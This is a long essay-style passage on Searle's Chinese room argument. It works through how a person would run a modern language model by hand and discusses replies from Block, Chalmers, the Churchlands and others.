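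*Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true* (2019) gives another reason for caution, because it argues that the notion of an algorithm keeps changing. Its example is Google Translate, whose program keeps changing and depends on huge amounts of training data. The paper claims that the translation function is computable in practice but not by a Turing machine, though it allows that opponents may deny that Google Translate is really an algorithm. The changes would only inconvenience the room's operator, who could work through the version in use on a given day and get a new rulebook after each update.

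### Is interpreting a program the same as running it?

The best reply for Searle is that a person can carry out another machine's instructions one by one. *Virtual Machines and the Metaphysics of Science* (Sloman, 2009) quotes the general idea from Sloman's 1978 book that a program for one computer can run on any other if a second program simulates the first computer, or if a compiler or interpreter translates the instructions. The program then runs on a "virtual machine", a computer that exists only through another program.

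This helps Searle more than the Church–Turing thesis does. Suppose the operator can only count up, count down and notice when he reaches zero. To multiply 17 by 23, one rulebook might have him count off seventeen groups of 23 marks, so that he reaches 391 without working out the partial products 161 and 230. Another might break long multiplication down into counting, so that he counts to 161, writes it down, does the same for 230, and then adds them by counting on from one number by the other. Either rulebook would satisfy the thesis, but an interpreter for long multiplication would take him through the partial products, with many small steps in between.

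Python programs usually depend on an interpreter, and programmers still say that the computer runs them. A supporter of strong AI who didn't count interpretation as running a program would also have to deny understanding to any computer that used an interpreter to run the right program, even though, on their view, only the program matters.

Searle's argument requires that when the operator interprets the computer's program, he is running it and not just simulating the computer. Searle held that a simulation need not have the properties of the original, just as a simulated storm is not weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland replied that the original may also have properties that the simulation lacks. So if the operator only simulates the computer, his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether the computer understands it.

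But this brings back the question of what runs the program. *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, a 2004 preprint, argues that Searle himself is not running the same program as the computer, because taking the program out of the room would stop the correct Chinese answers but leave him unaffected. Rapaport, in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, distinguished the program, the virtual machine and the process, which is the program as it executes, and argued that the process is what understands Chinese. Treating interpretation as running therefore lets Searle say that the room runs the right program, but it also lets his critics propose that something other than the operator understands Chinese.

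Filipović argued that Sprevak can keep his conclusions only by giving up part of his response or accepting one of the standard replies to Searle, in which case his objection depends on that reply. A similar difficulty arises if interpreting a program counts as running it. The room can then run any program that a digital computer can, and Sprevak's claim that it can't is false for those programs. If Sprevak answers that the interpreted program runs on a virtual machine and not on the operator, he is close to the systems reply. He could deny that interpreting counts as running, but he would have to explain why.

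According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor held in 1991 that a system instantiates a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next, with no person in between. On this view, the room would not instantiate the same machine as a Chinese speaker's brain, so it would be irrelevant to the claim that "strong equivalence" to such a brain is enough for speaking Chinese. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument. He objected that, on Fodor's account, the man fails to implement the steps precisely because he sets out to implement them, and that Fodor gave no argument for this.

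Searle seems right about programs. Turing was executing his chess program when he worked out its moves by hand, and it would be strange to deny that because he did it deliberately. Fodor's condition makes more sense as a requirement for the same kind of machine. Someone might think that understanding depends on parallel activity or exact timing, which the operator can't reproduce. Campero and colleagues thought that such requirements go against the letter of the view that computation determines consciousness, though arguably not its spirit. The requirements certainly conflict with the strong AI that Searle attacked. If only a program's instructions matter, the room can run the same algorithm as a digital computer.

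### A machine that looks up its conversation

Searle never said what the room's algorithm is. His 1990 example, a rule for putting one squiggle next to another, makes it easy to imagine the algorithm as a long list of questions with ready-made answers. Block had already described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

In a thought experiment, programmers take every possible typed conversation that would fit into an hour and store the ones in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and copies out the next line. It always replies sensibly, but it only matches strings and copies them.

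Block was arguing for what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. It implies that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but he attributed this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. He compared the machine, which can only repeat the answers its programmers supplied, to a man who courts someone by reciting romantic lines that another person whispers to him.

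Neither diagnosis automatically applies to a program that calculates its answers. If a programmer changes the entry for 23 × 17 in a table of products to 400, the entry for 23 × 18 stays the same. In long multiplication, a mistake about 7 × 3 affects every product that uses it. The answers depend on one another because the same few rules produce them, and the rules may produce answers that no programmer ever considered. This doesn't show that long multiplication involves understanding. But if someone's reason for denying that the table understands is that it only copies stored answers, they need a different reason to deny that the program understands.

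Supporters of strong AI can therefore agree with Block about his machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey complained that Searle treats functionalism (the view that mental states are defined by what they do) as if it were concerned only with outward behavior. Functionalists care how a system produces its answers, so they need not accept that a conversation manual understands a language. Rey sketched a "modest mind" that would perceive, draw inferences, make decisions based on its goals, and translate sentences into and out of its own internal representations. Searle would say, correctly, that a person could also carry out all of this by hand, but readers who picture a phrase book are judging a different program.

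### Why the rulebook must contain procedures

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) used arithmetic to argue that the rulebook couldn't be a table. The people outside can ask in Chinese for the sum or product of any two whole numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567, so there are infinitely many possible questions. A table would need an entry for each one, which a rulebook with finitely many pages can't hold. The rulebook must therefore contain general procedures, such as rules for adding digits and carrying.

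One weakness is that nobody can ask infinitely many questions or write an infinitely long number on a slip of paper. A native speaker would also give up on a sum with a million digits. If the judge has only an hour, the number of possible questions is finite, so a finite table could cover them. Choi conceded that Block's challenge "appears to survive" for conversations of limited length, but argued that the table would be physically impossible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table that stored a 100-word reply to every possible 100-word conversation would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Arithmetic alone would require a huge table, because there are nearly 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers and a judge could write down any one of them in a minute or two.

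Searle asks us to imagine a person who uses the rulebook by hand and later memorizes it, but no person could search or memorize a table larger than the universe. Physical impossibility doesn't rule out a thought experiment, and Block never claimed that anyone could build his machine. But if we imagined someone searching or memorizing such a table, we would have little reason to trust our reactions. Even if we could trust them, they would be about a table, not the programs that computers run.

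Choi also proposed a way to measure the difference, called "intelligence density." A system's density is log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce and *C* is the length of its full description, including stored data but not working memory. A table of one-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is about 0.01. A table of products up to 99 × 99 has roughly 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits, so its density is about a hundred times lower. The rules for long multiplication stay the same length however large the numbers get, so their density grows without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of independent outputs grows without bound, and that it "memorizes" if its description must grow with that number.

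A circuit for adding numbers needs about twice as many components to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays roughly constant, and Choi classes it as computing without knowing. But a general program may give exactly the same sums for every number the circuit can handle. The measure therefore distinguishes systems by how they would extend to larger problems, a difference that tests limited to numbers the circuit can handle would not reveal.

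Choi claimed that the rulebook "must know, because it must contain the computation that generalizes", but this follows only from Choi's definition of "knows". By that definition, a short program that multiplies numbers of any length knows multiplication. Searle thought that an adding machine understands nothing, and many people who aren't persuaded by the Chinese room would agree. The argument from arithmetic establishes only that a usable rulebook can't consist entirely of stored answers, not which procedures it contains. Repeated addition and long multiplication both work for numbers of any length, and the instructions for either would fit on a page.

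## What would a person have to do to run a language model by hand?

The instructions for running a present-day language model would also fit on a few pages, and they involve little more than multiplying, adding and comparing numbers. But the operator could not produce any Chinese without a second document, a table of several billion weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and they normally stay fixed when the trained model runs. Suppose the operator has both documents, and someone outside hands him a question in Chinese about the man with the burned hamburger.

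### From a slip of Chinese to the next token

A language model repeatedly predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. This section uses figures that are realistic for a fairly small model: 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 32 layers, which are successive stages of calculation.

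The operator splits the question into tokens and looks each one up in a table, which gives him a list of 4,096 numbers, called a vector, for each token. From here on he handles only numbers, and most of his work is multiplying vectors by tables of weights. He multiplies the first number in the vector by the first weight in a row of the table, the second number by the second weight, and so on, then adds up the products. Each row gives him one number of a new vector.

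Every layer begins with attention, the step that lets earlier tokens affect later ones. The operator multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors, called its query, key and value. He then compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the results determine how much each token's value counts when he adds the values together.

Suppose the text has only two tokens, "burned" and "hamburger", and vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096. The operator is working on "hamburger", whose vector is (2, 1). The query table has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). The first row gives 1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the query is (1, 2). Suppose he has already worked out the keys and values in the same way:

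| | "burned" | "hamburger" |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Score: query (1, 2) times key | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| Score divided by √2, the square root of the vector's length | 2.121 | 0.707 |
| *e* (about 2.718) raised to that power | 8.34 | 2.03 |
| Share of the total, 10.37 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Share times value | (8, 0) | (0, 2) |

Adding the last row gives (8, 2), so most of what attention contributes to "hamburger" here comes from "burned". The fourth and fifth rows turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, a step called softmax. Real models run many of these attention steps in parallel in each layer and adjust the queries and keys for each token's position in the text.

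The operator multiplies the result by another table of weights and adds the product to the vector he started with. He then multiplies this new vector by a larger table and sets negative results to zero or applies a similar rule. He multiplies by one more table to get back to 4,096 numbers and adds these to the new vector. That completes one layer. The other 31 layers have the same steps but different weights.

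After the last layer, he takes the vector of the final token and multiplies it by a table with 128,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and he uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and he could roll a hundred-sided die to choose one. He adds the chosen token to the text and starts again to get the next one.

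### Five hundred years for one token

In the example, the operator multiplied each weight in the query table by one number and added the product to a total. Nearly all the model's weights are used this way, so a common rule of thumb is two operations per weight per token. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 16 billion operations per token, which would take 507 years at one operation a second.

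We can check this by counting the work step by step, for a token that comes after 1,000 others:

| Work for one token | Operations | Time at one operation a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weight tables in the 32 layers (6.95 billion weights) | 13.9 billion | 440 years |
| Attention to 1,000 earlier tokens | 0.52 billion | 17 years |
| Scores for 128,000 tokens (0.52 billion weights) | 1.05 billion | 33 years |
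| Total | 15.5 billion | 490 years |

The two figures differ because the rule of thumb includes the look-up table, from which the operator only copies, and leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys, which use no weights. Both are low estimates for a person, who needs sleep and can't multiply two four-digit numbers in a second. Turing took about half an hour to work out a chess move on his paper machine, and the operator needs nearly nine million times as long to produce one token.

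The operator would need almost 25,000 years to answer a 20-token question in 30 tokens, since he has to process every token except the last one he writes. This assumes that he keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in his notes; recalculating them would take even longer. At 500 numbers a page, the weights fill 16 million pages, while the list for a single token fills just over eight. The weights would make a stack about 800 metres high if they were printed on both sides of ordinary paper.

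### Which part is the rulebook?

The short instructions contain nothing specific to Chinese, so it would be misleading to equate them with the rulebook in Searle's 1990 version, and the weights with the baskets of symbols. If someone replaced the weights with those of a model for English, the operator would follow the same few pages and produce English, or gibberish if the new weights were random.

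Searle's sample rule, about putting one squiggle next to another, specifies what to do with particular signs. No line in the model's instructions does this, and neither does any single weight. The look-up table and the final scoring table have a row for each token, but the operator applies the weights between them to every token. If he wanted to know why he had written one character and not another, he would find no rule that explained it, only about 16 billion multiplications and additions.

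Searle's original scene was closer to a language model in one respect, because its instructions were also useless without stored material. Schank's restaurant script was in the first batch of Chinese writing, and the English rules for using it were separate. But Schank's group could read their script and say which line was about paying the bill, whereas nobody can read a page of weights that way. It takes research to find out what the weights encode.

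The boundary between instructions and data also depends on how someone writes the program down. A weight is data if the instruction is "Multiply by the number on page 9, line 4", but it is part of the instruction if that reads "Multiply by 0.37". If every instruction were written the second way, the operator would have billions of short rules and no table of weights, but he would do the same calculations. Searle's argument therefore shouldn't depend on where the boundary lies. The operator needs both the instructions and the weights to answer in Chinese, and a supporter of strong AI would attribute understanding, if at all, to a system that runs them together. So the rulebook has to include both.

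Picturing only the few pages of instructions is misleading, because on their own they describe little more than a calculator. Picturing a dictionary is equally misleading. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) describes a variant of the room in which the person has only a dictionary of common word transition probabilities, which give how often one word follows another. The paper restricts him to word statistics because a rulebook could otherwise contain explicit rules about the effects of actions. It compares him to young children who repeat stock phrases at the right moment without understanding each word, and argues that his method skips the reasoning needed to infer causes.

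That may be a good description of someone with such a dictionary, but the operator of a language model doesn't have one. He can't look up how likely "hamburger" is to follow "burned". He has to calculate it, and the result depends on all the earlier text, because attention has mixed the earlier tokens into the vector he is using. The weights also couldn't be a list of ready-made conversations like the one in Block's machine, because 8 billion numbers are far too few to store such a list.

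Many current systems combine a language model with other code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", which is code that prepares the model's input, processes its answers and calls other tools. A person running such a system by hand would have to follow this code too. Like Schank's programs, the code consists of explicit instructions, so Searle's picture of a rulebook fits it better than it fits the weights.

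### What changes when a person does the arithmetic

If the operator makes no mistakes, he writes down every number the computer would have calculated. He and the computer therefore not only compute the same function but also go through the same steps.

To reproduce every number, the operator has to round his results the same way the computer does. Suppose he keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If he works from left to right, he first gets 1,004, which he rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives him 1,004 again, which he also rounds to 1,000. If he adds the two 4s first, he gets 1,008, which he rounds to 1,010. The instructions must therefore also specify the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference like this could determine which one he writes down.

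A computer chip built for this work does thousands of multiplications at the same time, while the operator does one at a time. But he can work through a weight table row by row and get the same intermediate numbers, because no row's calculation depends on the result of another row.

In Searle's room, the person handles Chinese signs all day, and although he can't read them, he might notice that one often follows another. When he runs a language model, he sees Chinese only when he looks up the tokens and again, centuries later, when he writes one down. In between, he sees only columns of figures. But he can identify digits by their shapes alone, which is all Searle meant by calling symbols "formal", so Searle's description of a program still fits the language model.

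Because the operator handles only numbers, it is even more certain that he learns no Chinese. But his ignorance is also weaker evidence that the system doesn't understand Chinese, since someone who recorded the voltages of a Chinese speaker's neurons one at a time would not learn Chinese either. Searle would again point to the brain's causal powers, but then his reason for treating the two cases differently is those powers, not the operator's ignorance.

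### Too large and too slow to judge?

Many critics think our reactions to the room are unreliable because the real process would be so large and slow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle's argument depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that other considerations can override such intuitions. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with while discussing the room with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

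Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in *The Mind's I* and, in their reply, misquoted him as writing "a few slips of paper". Searle's phrase was "bits of paper", with no amount given. He accused them of fabricating a quotation that "runs dead opposite" to what he had said. Dennett admitted the mistake in *The New York Review of Books* but denied that it was deliberate. Someone who imagines a desk covered in notes rather than 16 million pages may find it easier to dismiss the idea that the whole system understands Chinese.

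Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. On this view, a fast computer could be intelligent even though the operator, running the same program, is not. But slowness matters less for the operator than for an animal escaping a predator, because the question on his slip of paper doesn't change while he works on it. Searle was also asking about understanding, not speed. Maudlin denied that extreme slowness rules out thought or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. A computer that writes 50 tokens a second is faster than the operator by a much larger factor, 800 billion, but it is hard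 to see why any ratio should rule out understanding.

Pinker instead questioned our judgment. He thought that Searle had slowed the computation down so much that we no longer think of it as understanding, because understanding is usually much faster. This objection barely weakens the conclusion that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, since he would have only figures to work with at any speed. It is stronger against the feeling that a man and a huge amount of paper obviously can't understand Chinese together. We have no experience of systems that take 25,000 years to answer a question, so we have never tested our judgments about them. The systems reply requires only that our judgment about the man and the paper together be doubtful.

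*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) goes further and calls the room an impossible scenario. It treats the room as a variation on the Turing test, so an answer that came far too slowly would not convince anyone that a Chinese speaker was inside, and the argument would lose its point. This reasoning seems hasty, because the people outside could read a transcript with the times removed, and the operator's failure to understand Chinese doesn't depend on whether he fools anybody.

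The same paper discusses computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that a giant look-up table would seem irrelevant to intelligence, which would make the difference between exponential and polynomial growth philosophically important. Block's table grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, allowing one more word multiplies the number of possible texts by 10,000. The operator's work on a language model grows far more slowly, because each earlier token adds only about six days of attention calculations to the centuries he already spends on the next token. So someone who rejects the table because of its exponential size has no reason yet to reject the model. An ordinary computer can very quickly do the operations that would take a person five hundred years.

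Supporters of strong AI also can't object to the 500 years alone, since the theory they rely on ignores time limits. When the Churchlands explained in Scientific American (1990) why a computer should be able to pass the Turing test, they assumed it had "sufficient time".

Searle considered whether mental features might emerge from a system that is big and complex enough. He allowed that this was possible but wrote that it "has nothing to do with computation". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also stresses that Searle formulated his argument to be independent of technological developments. He did not discuss speed in the 1990 article, but his reply works better for speed than for size. A program specifies which steps to take but not how long each one lasts, so it is still the same program on a slow laptop. But the number of steps and the number of weights are part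 of the program. A model with 8 billion weights is a different program from one with eight, so a supporter of strong AI can claim that only very large programs produce understanding and still appeal to nothing besides computation.

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) removes the limits on speed by replacing the person in the room with an unlimited processor. It holds that one could still "manipulate symbols for eternity and never reach *understanding*". But in the original thought experiment, we accepted that the operator understood no Chinese because he could tell us so in English and because we could imagine being him. An unlimited processor gives us no such report, and nobody can imagine being one. To say that it understands nothing, we would need an independent reason, such as Searle's axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

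### What people say when asked

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarized the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One of them, as listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to a blogger's account of the results, SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67 percent said that it doesn't understand and 18 percent said that it does.

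The majority is large, but "Chinese room" in the question could mean either the operator or the whole system, and someone who accepts the systems reply would answer differently for each. The blog also reports that 33 percent of respondents were functionalists about consciousness. Since only 18 percent thought that the room understands, some functionalists probably denied that this system understands, perhaps because they were picturing a phrase book, while allowing that other systems could have minds because of how they work.

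According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. He was testing whether a second mind arises, so a different experiment would be needed to find out whether size and speed affect people's judgments. A researcher could describe SAM's restaurant script to one group of readers and the 16 million pages to another, vary how long the answers take, and ask separately whether the operator understands and whether the system does. If readers' judgments about the system changed while their judgments about the operator stayed the same, that would be evidence for Pinker's diagnosis.

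## Is a running program nothing but syntax?

Searle's argument from the axioms starts from the premise that computer programs are purely formal, and it doesn't depend on our judgment of a man with 16 million pages of numbers. But it reaches a conclusion about machines only if running a program adds nothing relevant to its form. Many of Searle's critics agree that a program is only syntax but think that a computer running one is more than syntax.

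### From the text to the machine

The operator's instructions and weights couldn't answer any questions if they just sat in a warehouse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett noted that a program on a shelf can't cause anything, not even simple addition. A computer adds numbers because some of its voltages change others.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) tried to say exactly how a program's text relates to the machine running it. On his account, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. To test this, we sort the system's physical states into types and match each type with a state in the program. We then check that whenever the program goes from state A to state B on a certain input, the physical state that matches A reliably causes the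 one that matches B when the system receives that input.

Chalmers holds that a system implements a program only if it *would* respond correctly to every input the program covers, including inputs that never arrive. A program for a turnstile, for example, could have two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin leaves the turnstile unlocked and a push leaves it locked, whatever state it was in before. A working turnstile implements this program. A film of the turnstile doesn't, even if it shows every change in the right order, because putting a coin in front of the screen wouldn't unlock anything.

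The states of larger programs have many components, and Chalmers thought it natural to require a separate physical part for each. In the room, these parts could be slips of paper. What the operator writes on one slip depends on what is written on the others, so changing one slip leads to changes in others. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers therefore treated the slips as a working mechanism and not just a pile of symbols. The operator passes effects from one slip to the next, which Chalmers thought a simple look-up table could do.

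Chalmers agreed with Searle that the definition of a computation is purely syntactic and that no mere program could have a mind. He objected that Searle's argument treats a program and its implementation as the same thing. If "program" means the text, Searle's first axiom, that programs are purely formal, is true, but the argument shows only that no text is enough for a mind, which supporters of strong AI already believe. If "program" means the running machine, the conclusion is the one Searle wanted, but the axiom now means that a physical process is purely formal, and Searle would have to argue for that.

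### A recipe and a cake

Chalmers illustrated the mistake with a parody:

1. A recipe is purely syntactic.
2. Syntax is not enough to make anything crumbly.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The premises seem true, but people who follow recipes make cakes every day. A recipe specifies a physical process that produces something crumbly, even though neither the recipe nor the syntax it consists of is crumbly.

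Searle could answer that the cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter. A recipe specifies its ingredients, so someone who used sand and glue would not have followed it. A program doesn't specify any materials, which is why Searle could imagine a computer made of toilet paper and small stones. The parody may even seem to support him, since a recipe's text can't make a cake crumbly without the right ingredients.

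By Chalmers's own theory, crumbliness is a poor comparison. He called a property an "organizational invariant" if it depends only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. Digestion isn't one, because if someone replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, no food would break down. Crumbliness isn't one either, and neither is being a storm, which is why a simulated storm is not weather. But a simulation of a system with a causal loop does contain a causal loop, whatever the computer is made of.

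A parody about causal loops would therefore be better. Its premises would be that programs are syntactic, that syntax alone contains no causal loops, and that some machines do contain them. Its conclusion would be that running a program is never enough to produce a causal loop. That is false, because a program that keeps using its last result to calculate the next one produces a loop on any hardware, with no special ingredient. So Searle's inference is invalid as it stands, even if we set aside examples that need ingredients such as flour and butter. But neither parody shows whether understanding is more like a causal loop or more like digestion.

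Chalmers argued that conscious experience is like the loop. Suppose two systems have the same causal pattern but different experiences because one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips. We could turn the first into the second by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere along the way, two systems would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. We could then install the silicon version of that tenth beside the neural version, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change an experience of red into one of blue. But the causal pattern stays the same, so the person would behave exactly as before and, Chalmers argued, couldn't notice the change. He found this so implausible that he rejected the assumption that the two systems have different experiences.

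Chalmers then applied the argument to the Chinese room. In his version, tiny demons replace a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one, each doing the work of the neuron it replaced. One demon then takes over its neighbor's work and keeps notes, and this repeats until a single demon is running around among billions of slips of paper. The causal pattern hasn't changed, so he concluded that the experiences haven't changed either, and he attributed them to the whole system rather than to the demon.

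A defender of Searle can accept the result that Chalmers found absurd and say that experience may change or disappear without any effect on behavior. Chalmers's argument also begins with a program that copies a brain neuron by neuron. He called this "the thin end of the wedge", because if even one program can produce a mind when a person carries it out by hand, the Chinese room doesn't rule out others. That is a good reply to the claim that *no* program is enough to produce a mind, but it gives us no reason to think that a language model understands anything, since nobody makes a language model by replacing neurons in a Chinese speaker.

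### Waving a magnet in the dark

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, complained that Searle's third axiom, that syntax isn't enough for semantics, already does 90 percent of the work of his conclusion. They also thought it begged the question, because AI research was based on the hope that the right arrangement of syntactic elements, with the right inputs and outputs, would produce cognition. To show that the Chinese room gives the axiom no real support, they invented a similar argument about light:

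1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. Light is essentially luminous.
3. Forces alone are neither the same as luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism are neither the same as light nor sufficient for it.

They imagined someone making this argument soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays dark. It may seem obvious that moving forces around could never produce light.

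But Maxwell was right. The man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If he pumps it once a second, the waves are 300,000 kilometres long, whereas waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The room does contain a kind of light, although nobody can see it. Churchland and Churchland concluded that the Chinese room might likewise seem to contain no meaning only because we know so little about what meaning is. They did not expect traditional symbol-processing programs to think, but their reason was that these programs failed at tasks that brains do easily.

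The luminous room is a good objection to using the Chinese room to prove the third axiom. If we can't see how one thing could consist of another, that may be due to our ignorance. But people came to accept Maxwell's theory because light and electromagnetic waves turned out to share so many properties, such as their speed, whereas supporters of strong AI had no comparable theory of meaning. The analogy weakens the case for the axiom but gives us no reason to think the axiom is false.

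Searle thought the comparison failed because light has physical effects and formal symbols don't. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic waves do, and in 1864 they still had much to discover about that. The 0s and 1s of a program, he argued, have only abstract properties, which we already know. He thought this left his opponents with a dilemma. If syntax is purely formal, it has no causal powers and the comparison with magnetism fails. If they appeal to the physics of the computer, the comparison may work, but they have abandoned strong AI, which holds that the hardware is irrelevant.

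### Neither the text nor the hardware

Chalmers's account lets supporters of strong AI argue that a running program's causal pattern produces understanding, whatever the machine is made of. Suppose two computers run the same program, one made of silicon and the other of water pipes. They differ in weight and speed, but they have the same causal pattern, because when the program goes from state A to state B, the physical state that matches A causes the one that matches B in both machines. The pattern is a physical fact about each machine, since cutting a wire or blocking a pipe could destroy it, but it doesn't depend on silicon or water.

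Searle almost allowed for this himself. He wrote that the only power symbols have as symbols is "the power to cause the next step in the program" while the machine is running. Chalmers's pattern consists only of a very large number of such steps, connected in a particular way. Searle could reply that he saw no reason why more of these steps should produce meaning, but that is a different objection from saying that symbols have no causal powers.

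Searle often summed up strong AI with the slogan that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. On Chalmers's view, the program isn't the mind, and only a system that runs the program can have a mind. Supporters of strong AI who take this view have to give up the slogan, but they can keep the claim that Searle attacked in 1980, that a computer with the right program understands.

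They still have to explain where meaning comes from. Chalmers conceded that this is a substantial question about implementations, just as it is about brains. He also thought that causal organization can't fully explain every mental state, because knowledge and some kinds of belief depend partly on a person's surroundings. Dennett held that reorganizing a material object by programming it is precisely what could give it a mind. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought it unlikely that, in practice, the right programs could run on anything except human brains.

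### Chess moves and share prices

Searle had another reason for thinking that symbols have no meaning of their own. He imagined deciding, while in the room, to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves. Someone looking in through the window might take them for stock market predictions. Searle asked which of these meanings the system was supposed to be producing, and saw no limit to the number of interpretations people could give the same symbols.

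He made reinterpretation sound too easy. Suppose the symbol for "hamburger" always means that a knight moves to the square f3. A story that mentions hamburgers three times in a row would then require a knight to arrive on f3 three times with no other moves in between. The observer could give the symbol a different meaning each time, but then her list of meanings, not the system's rules, would be producing the chess game. An interpretation of the system has to fit all its rules, including the answers they would produce to questions nobody has asked.

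Sums in which letters stand for digits show how structure reduces the number of possible interpretations. If A + B = C and the letters stand for different digits from 1 to 9, there are 32 solutions, such as 1 + 2 = 3 and 5 + 3 = 8. But SEND + MORE = MONEY has only one solution, 9,567 + 1,085 = 10,652, if different letters stand for different digits and no number begins with 0. The longer sum has fewer solutions because several letters occur more than once, so changing the digit for one of them changes the sum in more than one place.

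However, the puzzle has only one solution because we already know that the letters stand for digits in an addition. Searle was asking what would determine the subject in the first place. Consider a machine that combines two symbols, P and Q, in any order:

| Rule | Adding whole numbers, with P as "even" and Q as "odd" | Multiplying, with P as "positive" and Q as "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| P and P give P | Even + even = even | Positive × positive = positive |
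| P and Q give Q | Even + odd = odd | Positive × negative = negative |
| Q and Q give P | Odd + odd = even | Negative × negative = positive |

If the machine is adding, P has to mean "even", because otherwise the first rule would make the sum of two odd numbers odd. If it is multiplying, P has to mean "positive" for a similar reason. The symbols therefore have only one possible reading for each subject, but the rules don't determine whether the machine is adding or multiplying.

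Much larger systems have the same problem. Someone could assign a number to everything that comes up in Chinese conversations, say 4,071 to hamburgers, and define relations between the numbers to match the relations between the things. She could then read every answer as a statement about numbers. This reading would be silly, but it would fit the rules perfectly because it has the same structure as the ordinary one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wakefield defended computational accounts of meaning against the objection that they conflict with our intuitions, but still thought that such accounts suffer from a "pernicious indeterminacy".

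Searle was therefore right that a system's rules don't determine what its symbols are about, although his chess and stock market examples don't show it. But the same is true of brains. An observer could treat the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons as a code for share prices, and the speaker would still be thinking about hamburgers. Searle would say that her thoughts have their meaning intrinsically, however others interpret them. But then being able to reinterpret a system's states doesn't show that they have no meaning of their own. The encyclopedia's example is a photograph of Turing, which is a picture of him because of how it was made, even if someone takes it for a picture of another man. Many philosophers think that causal connections of some kind could also give a computer's states their meaning. If so, we would have to look at a system's connections to the world, which researchers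 call grounding, as well as at its rules.

The linguist Emily Bender argues that language models manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning, a claim that resembles Searle's third axiom. But Searle's claim is about the symbols in any program, whatever data it uses, while Bender's is about what a system can learn from text alone. Distinguishing a program from its implementation doesn't answer her argument, because a running model could have a rich causal structure and still have acquired all of it from text.

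### Who decides what counts as a symbol?

In March 1990, a few months after his *Scientific American* article, Searle told the American Philosophical Association that even syntax exists only relative to an observer. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, pointed out that if you open up a home computer, you are unlikely to find any 0s or 1s, only voltages that people have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s. A carburetor can be made of brass or steel but has to produce certain physical effects, whereas a computer only needs parts to which someone can assign 0s and 1s. A cognitive scientist had even suggested that a computer could be made from trained pigeons.

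Searle concluded that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. *Searle's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. If many kinds of things can run a program, then anything can, so syntax is not intrinsic to physics. In The New York Review of Books, Searle called this conclusion a natural extension of the Chinese room argument, which he said had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. He later wrote that the point was obvious and that he should have seen it ten years earlier.

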